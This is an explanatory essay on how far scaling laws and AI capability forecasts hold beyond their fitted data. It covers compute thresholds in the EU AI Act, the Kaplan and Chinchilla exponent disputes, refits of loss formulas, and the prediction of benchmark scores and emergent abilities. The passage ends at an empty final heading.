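# How far scaling-law and AI capability forecasts can be trusted beyond their data, and what safety policy rests on them

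## What it means to extend a fitted curve beyond its data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from its size, the amount of data it learns from, or the computation used to train it. Researchers train a series of models, mostly small and cheap ones, and fit a curve to the results. They then use the curve to estimate how well a much larger model should perform before anyone pays to train it. Capability forecasters similarly plot the test scores of past models against their release dates and extend the line.

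Developers use these curves to plan training runs. Lawmakers and safety teams now use them for the more demanding task of writing rules for models that nobody has trained yet, which they must judge by what older models did. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) calls the computation spent on training "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Under *Recital 112* (Mishcon de Reya's online edition), a developer should notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the legal threshold. Because developers allocate computation in advance, they can learn this before training starts, when there is no model to test.

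Proposals from inside the industry have the same structure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for safety standards tied to how well a model predicts text. Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress to "further transformative capabilities" at a particular level of that measure, and adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

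Introductory statistics courses warn against extending a fitted line beyond its data. OpenStax's *Predictions and Prediction Intervals* gives the example of a straight line that fits children's heights from age three to age ten. Using it to predict the height of a 25-year-old man would be a mistake, because nobody has checked that the line continues past ten. The line's fitted range is ages three to ten, the span of the data behind it. Its validity range is the span over which it predicts within a stated error, which can be wider or narrower than the fitted range. The line might predict well at eleven and must fail somewhere before twenty-five, but nobody can tell where from data that stop at age ten.

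### The quantities involved

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the standard kind of language model there is a simple approximation, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

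Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train.

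Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model does this on text held back from training. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half. Some developers report the same quantity as log-perplexity.

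Loss L tends to fall with compute C along a power law, L = a × C⁻ᵇ, so multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) applies the power law only to the part of the loss above a fixed floor, because no model can fully predict what comes next in a text. This floor matters a great deal in the worked example below.

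A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Models are usually tested on benchmarks after reinforcement learning, a further stage of training in which the developer rewards successful answers and actions. Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code at this stage, and that this stage does not affect the pretraining loss. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

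### From compute to danger

FLOP and loss matter to regulators only because of what can be inferred from them. Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the chain of inference in *Training Compute Thresholds*: compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", good enough for deciding which models deserve a closer look but too crude for deciding what precautions a model needs. It helps to split "capabilities" into test scores, which researchers measure, and real-world work, which concerns policymakers. That gives four links: compute to loss, loss to test scores, test scores to real-world work, and real-world work to risk.

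The link between compute and loss has the most controlled evidence. The relation between loss and test scores is rougher. Heim and Koessler point to tasks on which scores jumped, or seemed to jump, while loss improved gradually, and to others on which larger models did worse than smaller ones.

Benchmark scores are hard to translate into real work for a more basic reason. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which each extra point represents the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. If that is right, a straight line of benchmark scores could correspond to steady, slowing or explosive growth in usefulness. Capability is also getting harder to measure at the top end, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving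 rapidly*, a report from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems' capabilities.

There is hardly a curve to extend from a model's performance on real work to the danger it poses. Heim and Koessler list other factors that determine the risk: how many people want to misuse a model and how capable they are, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. Researchers can test some of these factors directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices work through a simulated version of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The assessors then compare the groups' success rates. Each such test covers one model, one group of people and one sequence of steps.

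Each link has its own range of validity. For loss, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to particle-physics models and then tested it on five more, trained with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. The law predicted the loss of all five to within one percent. For benchmark accuracy, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below three percentage points on models with up to 6.7 times the fitted compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecasts the share of problems that a model solves within a given number of attempts. On one benchmark, its forecasts were useful only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The papers use different models and error measures, so their results cannot be used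 to rank the links. The results do mean that a good record of predicting loss cannot substitute for a record of predicting anything later in the chain, and a compute threshold needs all four links to hold at once.

### Five ways of leaving the fitted range

A forecast extrapolates beyond its fitted range when it applies to larger models, a changed training method, a different measure, different tasks, or later dates.

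Researchers have studied extrapolation to larger scale more than any other kind, though often over modest distances. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) includes a "far extrapolation" test on seven large models that lie 1.7 to 5.4 times beyond the compute of the roughly 400 models used in the fit. Policy questions routinely involve extrapolating by factors of a hundred or more.

A change in method can move the curve itself, and scaling up the old method would not have revealed this. Heim and Koessler (2024) discuss scaling laws that describe performance as a function of pretraining compute alone, but they cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Smaller changes can matter too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning on mathematics and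 code. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the score rose by 5.66 points per unit of log compute with mathematics alone and by 9.52 points with the mixture, so anyone who used one slope to predict the other would have been badly wrong. A change in data quality can also move the curve, since scaling laws assume that added data is of the same quality, as *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes.

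It is easy to switch measures without noticing. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model is no more capable. A loss limit set for OpenAI's models would therefore mean something different for Anthropic's, even though both companies report "loss". Moving from loss to accuracy, or from accuracy to hours of human labour saved, is an even larger change of measure.

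A curve fitted to one benchmark is also of little use for predicting scores on another, because scores on different tasks respond to scale in different ways. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies this diversity as a major obstacle to prediction. Heim and Koessler note that on some tasks where larger models did worse, scores rose again with still larger models. A forecaster with data only from the decline would have confidently predicted that it would continue.

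A later date is the oddest of the five, since time itself does not cause progress. The date is a proxy for spending, hardware, methods and data, all of which have been growing. A trend over time holds as long as their combined growth keeps its pace, but sometimes that pace changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index of many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe a sharper break at OpenAI, where loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

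Real forecasts tend to involve several of these things at once. For example, using small training runs from 2024 to judge whether a model in 2027 could help an amateur build a weapon involves all five.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory wants to predict the loss of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. It trains seven smaller models, evenly spaced in log compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, and fits a straight line to log loss against log compute. Based on Heim and Koessler's figures for the Nvidia A100, a common AI training chip, a single chip at full speed would need under an hour for the smallest run, a little over five weeks for the largest, and about a thousand years for the 10²⁵ FLOP run.

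Statistics has a standard formula for the uncertainty of such a prediction. In Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, the standard error of a new observation at the point x is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line, n is the number of points and x̄ is their average position. Here x is the base-ten logarithm of compute. The seven runs sit at 18, 18.5, 19 and so on up to 21, so x̄ is 19.5 and the sum in the denominator is 7.

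At the centre of the data, the last term is zero and the square root is 1.07. At x = 25, the last term is 5.5² / 7, or 4.32, and the square root is 2.34. The error band at 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore only about 2.2 times as wide as at the centre, although the target uses ten thousand times as much compute as the largest run in the data. If the scatter is half a percent of the loss, the 95% margin grows from about 1.4% to about 3%.

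That answer is reassuring, and the arithmetic is right, but it covers only how far off this estimate of the line might be if the true relation is a straight line. The formula has no term for the possibility that a straight line is the wrong shape. Penn State says the formula applies only when the relation is linear and x lies within the scope of the model.

Suppose the true loss has a floor, as it does in the usual scaling laws (among them the Chinchilla formula), and equals 1.7 + 2 × (C / 10¹⁸)^−0.15. The loss then falls from 3.70 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 2.41 at 10²¹. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the seven values passes within 2% of each and accounts for more than 99% of their variation. Extended to 10²⁵, the line predicts a loss of 1.34, with a 95% band from 1.22 to 1.46, but the true value is 1.88. The whole band lies below the floor of 1.7, which no model could reach with any amount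 of compute.

A careful analyst might have caught this, because the values at both ends of the range lie slightly above the line and those in the middle slightly below it, which suggests a curve. But with seven runs and random scatter of a percent or two, the pattern is easy to miss.

The same thing happens with real data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, two curves matched the observed scores well over the fitted range of compute, although one rises at a constant rate for ever and the other levels off towards a ceiling. Their match to the data gave no reason to prefer either curve beyond that range. The ceilings also came from the fit. On one mathematics benchmark, the estimated ceiling was 90.4% for one training recipe and 100% for the other, the latter only because the researchers had capped it there. The paper concludes that longer-range forecasts need separate validation.

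Validation here means predicting results that played no part in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) chooses between candidate trends by how well each predicts data it was not fitted to. This is a much better test than closeness of fit, but it only tests a trend over the range of the held-back data. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) provides a case close to the worked example. The researchers fitted loss curves for a method that enlarges the model during training, using runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. They then trained one model at eight times the largest fitted compute, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. From the same curves, and assuming that the new method and the ordinary one have the same floor on loss, they calculated that the new method's compute advantage would grow from 1.6-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP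 to 2.7-fold at 10²⁵. The check run used 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOP, so only the shape of the curve supports the forecast over the remaining factor of about 8,000 in compute.

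## Controlled training runs: how far loss curves have held

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the first step in making a scaling law as the choice of a recipe, meaning a rule for how the model's shape, training settings and data should change with scale. The formula that researchers most often fit to the resulting losses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

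L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor on loss described in the previous section. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third term is the extra loss from limited data. Fitting means finding values for E, A, B, α and β. A program starts from a grid of guesses, adjusts each guess until the fit stops improving, and keeps the best result.

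The formula also helps developers divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training compute C is about 6ND, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss shows that the best model size grows as Cᵃ, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is one half, and developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion.

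### The law that misled developers

The first influential estimate of a was much higher. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of a bend at the upper end. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text.

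Developers acted on this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly fewer tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent a in three ways. Recording which model reached the lowest loss at each level of compute gave 0.50. Fixing nine compute budgets and finding the model size with the lowest loss in each gave 0.49. Fitting the formula above gave 0.46. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 155 times larger, and an exponent of 0.50 implies one about 32 times larger.

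"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also tested its advice on a full-sized model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher but beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. The older models had been too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their developers would have had trouble noticing, because loss kept falling as models grew, though by less than it could have.

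Kaplan and colleagues had found an inconsistency in their own equations. Their compute law predicted that loss would fall with compute as C^−0.050. But their recipe increased the data so slowly that, by their separate law for data-limited training, loss could fall only as about C^−0.03. Beyond the point where the two curves crossed, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data could support. They put the crossing at roughly 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and considered it "many orders of magnitude away". About two years later, Gopher and Chinchilla each used around two thirds of that amount.

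### Why the exponent was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warmup and then lower it over the rest of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so most of the runs they compared had stopped before the rate came down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the old result and then corrected one thing after another. These are their exponents for RefinedWeb, one of their two datasets:

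| Procedure | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original | 0.835 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser settings for each model size, with no lowering of the rate | 0.497 |

Lowering the learning rate made little difference to the exponent, and the exponent in the final row matches Chinchilla's without that change. The other corrections mattered because each original flaw affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The fixed warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than some small models should have trained in total. The fixed batch size left small models with only a few hundred training steps.

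A flaw that fades with scale changes the slope of the line, so the error grows the further the line is extended beyond the data. If the flaw had affected every model equally, the line would have shifted up or down but kept its slope.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. These parameters are a small share of a large model's total, but they make up half the total in a model with about ten million other parameters. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, generated artificial training curves over Kaplan's range of sizes, and counted parameters Kaplan's way, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with all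 parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

The two explanations give different weight to counting, partly because they start from different numbers. Porian and colleagues began with Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song began with 0.73, the value after a correction for batch size. Both attribute the old exponent to conditions peculiar to small models. Pearce and Song also show that, counted Kaplan's way, the relation between compute and best model size is a curve that resembles a power law only over a limited range.

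### Two fits to the same experiments

Chinchilla's own formula had a problem too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. The published version, with its rounded values, is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

and the refit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

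The following table gives the loss each formula predicts for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes a hundred times the compute.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 1.937 | 1.814 | 0.123 |
| Refit | 1.974 | 1.886 | 0.088 |

At Chinchilla's size the two differ by less than 2%. But the published formula promises a 40% larger gain from the next hundredfold increase in compute. Its forecast of 1.814 even lies slightly below the refit's floor of 1.817, so on the refit no amount of compute would get there. (The refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the comparison is less exact than the decimals suggest.)

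Some of the gap comes from rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the data exponent at 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded values the predicted gain is 0.115, still well above the refit's. The rest comes from a mistake in the fitting program, which a lead author of the original paper later confirmed. The program averaged errors when it should have summed them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. The same mistake made the error bars far too narrow. The original range for *a* was 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

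The refit supports Chinchilla's practical advice. It gives an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concludes that the advice on splitting compute holds when the analysis is changed. The same experiments can therefore settle how to split compute between parameters and data while leaving open how much more compute would lower the loss. The best split depends on the balance between the two terms that shrink as parameters and data grow, but a forecast of the loss also needs the floor, which is the loss that remains however large both become.

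This uncertainty remains even after mistakes are corrected. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted each in the standard way. They then searched for other values of the five numbers that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of that range reflects careless fitting, since the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the best achievable. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits with errors within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

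Those factors would seem less bad if expressed as loss, because the loss curve is so flat at large scale. According to the refit, lowering loss by 1% from Chinchilla's level takes about twice the compute, and lowering it by 1% from the level of the larger model in the table takes about six times the compute. A forecast can therefore predict loss very accurately and still be nearly useless for estimating how much compute is needed to reach a given loss.

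Reported error bars rarely reflect any of this. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested standard 95% intervals in a simulation. Beyond the range of compute used for the fit, the intervals contained all the true values at once only 61% of the time.

### GPT-4's loss, predicted in advance

The best-known successful forecast extrapolated much further. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor, L = aCᵇ + c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

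OpenAI trained the small models by the same methodology as GPT-4, using infrastructure and optimisation methods that it had built to behave predictably at every scale. It did this because tuning a run of GPT-4's size by trial and error was not feasible. Kaplan's runs lacked this consistency because they used the same warmup and batch size for all models, which suited the small ones much less well than the larger ones.

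OpenAI also held the measure fixed by predicting loss on a single collection of text, its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and showed that a clean trend in average loss can hide differences between kinds of text. An accurate forecast of loss on code is therefore only indirect evidence about loss on other text, such as medical questions.

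Of the five ways of leaving the fitted range in the previous section, GPT-4's loss prediction involved only one, a larger scale. It is strong evidence that loss can be predictable over a factor of 10,000 when a single developer controls the recipe. It is also a single case, chosen for publication by the company that made the forecast. OpenAI showed the result on a chart without stating the error, and withheld the model's size, compute and training data, so nobody outside could repeat the exercise. (The report also predicted some coding scores, a harder problem that the next section takes up.)

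Academic and open projects have since tried long extrapolations in public. Delphi is a family of open models from the Marin Community, and FriendliAI's *About Delphi* gives the title of the accompanying 2026 report as *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same ambiguity in Delphi, which was one of their four sets of runs. Their finding is compatible with the title's claim, because a forecast can come true even when the data would have allowed quite different ones. One success does not make the next forecast from an equally loose fit any more reliable.

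### Where the curves bend

Standard scaling laws assume that every training token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula does so because they never used more tokens than their collection contained. Developers who run out of new text can still enlarge the model, but with limited returns. According to the refit, a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens cannot get below a loss of about 1.89, however many parameters it has. Kaplan and colleagues had found a similar limit, in that a model eight times larger needed about five times the data to avoid a penalty.

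Developers can also train on the same text more than once. A model learns less from later passes than from the first, and with enough passes and parameters it begins to memorise the text, at which point its loss on new text rises. A curve from single-pass training cannot be used to predict when this will happen. Stronger regularisation (training settings that discourage memorising) can restore a smooth decline, but researchers need new runs to find the curve for those settings.

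Some curves bend even with plenty of data. Kaplan's results have a lump where networks go from one layer to two, and the researchers left one-layer networks out of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in the relation between compute and loss, which is one reason they trained models as large as 16 billion parameters.

Broken neural scaling laws are formulas that join several power laws with smooth bends. Each bend adds three numbers to estimate: where it occurs, how sharp it is and how much the slope changes. Such a formula can describe a bend very well once there are data on both sides of it. If all the runs lie on one side, they hardly constrain those numbers, so the formula is no better than a single power law at predicting a later bend.

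The Chinchilla formula may also have the wrong shape, because it adds the effects of model size and data as if they were independent. *Skaling* (2026) lets the two interact. On one large set of runs, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range was three times its error inside. The choice of formula mattered more when there were fewer runs to fit. Letting the terms interact improved forecasts far outside the range by only about 6% when the fit used the full set, but reduced their error to about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's when the fit used only an L-shaped subset of the runs.

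Commercial developers have also moved away from the compute-optimal ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect millions of users must also pay to run the model, so they train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on far more text than the ratio recommends. FriendliAI notes that Delphi's recipe targets the compute-optimal ratio and that a smaller, overtrained model may suit heavy use better.

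A forecast based on compute alone can miss substantial differences in loss, because two models with the same training compute can divide it differently between parameters and tokens, even when neither developer has made a technical advance. Under the refit, spending Chinchilla's compute on 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens gives a predicted loss of 2.03 instead of 1.97. A model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters could reach 2.03 with less than a fifth of the compute. This calculation extends the formula beyond its data, since the original experiments used at most 500 billion tokens.

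### What small experiments can tell about large models

After the Kaplan episode, many researchers concluded that small models were a poor basis for scaling laws. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which researchers at Meta and New York University posted in August 2026 and revised in October, attributes the problem to poor tuning. The team fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models of 67 to 134 million, and reserved the 268-million size for the final test. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip.

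The researchers tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training, at each model size. When they used the best of 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It predicted the larger models' results accurately only with 256. Many researchers try only a small set of combinations, so they could easily miss a scaling law.

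Other choices mattered less. The researchers counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable law each time. This is compatible with Pearce and Song, who studied how to split a compute budget, not how well a law predicts loss. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, although the law was recognisable without it.

Tuning gets easier as models grow. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The number of settings that effectively mattered also fell with size, eventually to one. The researchers therefore recommend searching thoroughly on small models, where each run takes little compute, and then using the best settings on larger models with small adjustments. Porian and colleagues similarly found that tuning greatly improved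 the loss of their smaller models but barely changed that of their larger ones.

Exact predictions of loss do not extrapolate to larger models nearly as well. The researchers fitted several laws independently, each to 128 runs at each of four sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes because their estimates of the loss floor varied widely. More tuning would reduce the noise, but small models' losses are too far above the floor to show where it is. Mlodozeniec and Frei found the same weakness in much larger training runs.

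A case study in the paper illustrates the difference by comparing two positions for the normalisation layers in a transformer, the standard design for language models. These layers keep the model's internal numbers in a manageable range. The original transformer placed them after each main block of computation (post-norm), and the field took nearly three years to settle on placing them before (pre-norm). The study tested both at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, for less than the cost of five runs at one billion parameters. Pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster over the range tested, which matches the choice developers eventually made.

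But when the researchers extended the two curves, the result depended on the loss floor they assumed. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger scale if each design could have its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both shared one. The researchers could not tell from the runs which assumption was right. They chose pre-norm because it performed well near the data and was easy to tune, and they advise against picking a design by its extrapolated final loss.

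The method also requires the training data to stay the same. The paper assumes that models trained on the same dataset have equal capabilities if their loss is equal, and a few simple tests in the case study supported this. Equal loss doesn't imply equal capability when the data change, so the researchers limit their advice to changes in the model.

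## From loss to test scores: where prediction succeeds and fails

To forecast a benchmark score, researchers have traditionally fitted two curves, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. The first predicts a model's loss from its training compute, and the second converts the loss into a score. A common choice for the second is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing and levels off near the top:

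score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the score for guessing and a is the most a model can gain over guessing. L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. The two fits to the Chinchilla experiments in the previous section predicted losses of 1.814 and 1.886 for the same large model, a difference of 4%. On a test with four options per question, b is 25% and a is 75%. If L₀ is 1.9 and k is 20, those losses correspond to scores of 89% and 68%.

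The second curve adds its own error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tested logistic curves that were given each model's true loss rather than a forecast, and they still missed the scores by an average of 3.6 percentage points across 66 tasks. This is partly because an average loss doesn't show which tokens a model has learned to predict better. A method that used the losses on individual tokens was more accurate than the same method with only the average.

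### How many tasks follow a clean curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often loss predicts scores in a simple way, using results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of various sizes on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the other 28, scores either got worse as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

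The 39% figure is rough because the paper sorts tasks by the shape of their curves, without a numerical cut-off, and another team might have drawn the line elsewhere. The paper also counts abrupt rises as failures, although a logistic curve can be fitted to one afterwards. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties they found.

Their examples of how easily a trend changes are more worrying for forecasters. They compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second project, which had trained similar models on some of the same text. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell as loss decreased in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The projects used different model designs and question wording, and the first gave fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models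 showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

The relationship between loss and test scores can depend on the text researchers use to measure loss. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, fell on the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed to score much higher at the same loss. On another task, CoQA, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

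Training data account for much of this variation. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) examined how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on others and on downstream tasks. The pretraining data determined the relation. Model size, training settings and architecture generally had little effect, even between models as different as Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model.

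This result is the basis for the assumption in *Small-Scale Experiments* that equal loss means equal capability. The assumption is compatible with the 39% because, if the data stay fixed, all models may share one curve from loss to score even if nobody can extrapolate it. A developer could then use loss to show that two designs are equally good without knowing what either would score after a much larger training run.

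### Sudden jumps in ability

Test scores are hardest to extrapolate when they stay flat and then suddenly rise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

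People can also misjudge why a score stays flat as models grow. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded on the test with about eight times the compute and no significant change of architecture.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates most such jumps. Suppose a model must get L tokens right in a row to earn a point, and gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, it earns the point with probability pᴸ. The same arithmetic applies to any task with several steps, here with 20:

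| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% |

The success rate per step rises evenly, but success on the whole task goes from about 1% to 36%. A forecaster who saw only the first two rows and drew a straight line through the whole-task scores would predict about 9% for the last row. Small tests make the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 1.2% would more likely than not score zero on 50 such tasks and then seem unable to do them at all.

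Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but generated many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, occurred under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

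This explains how steady progress can look like a sudden change. The change still matters, because someone who needs 20 steps done correctly gets little from a model that completes 17. To predict it, a forecaster would still have to find a measure of partial success, predict how it will grow, and know how errors combine. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo assume that errors are independent, which they acknowledge is false for real models. If a model that gets one step right always gets the other 19 right too, a success rate of 80% per step means 80% on the whole task, rather than the 1.2% that independence would imply.

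Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that scores jump on many classification tasks, where answers are too short for small errors to accumulate.

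Some jumps remain even when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark, at intermediate points in their training. Besides accuracy, the researchers tracked the probability assigned to the right option and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities assigned to all the options. All three measures began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had removed jumps from LaMDA's results by using the Brier score, so that change of scoring rule removes jumps on some tests but not others.

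### The probability of wrong answers

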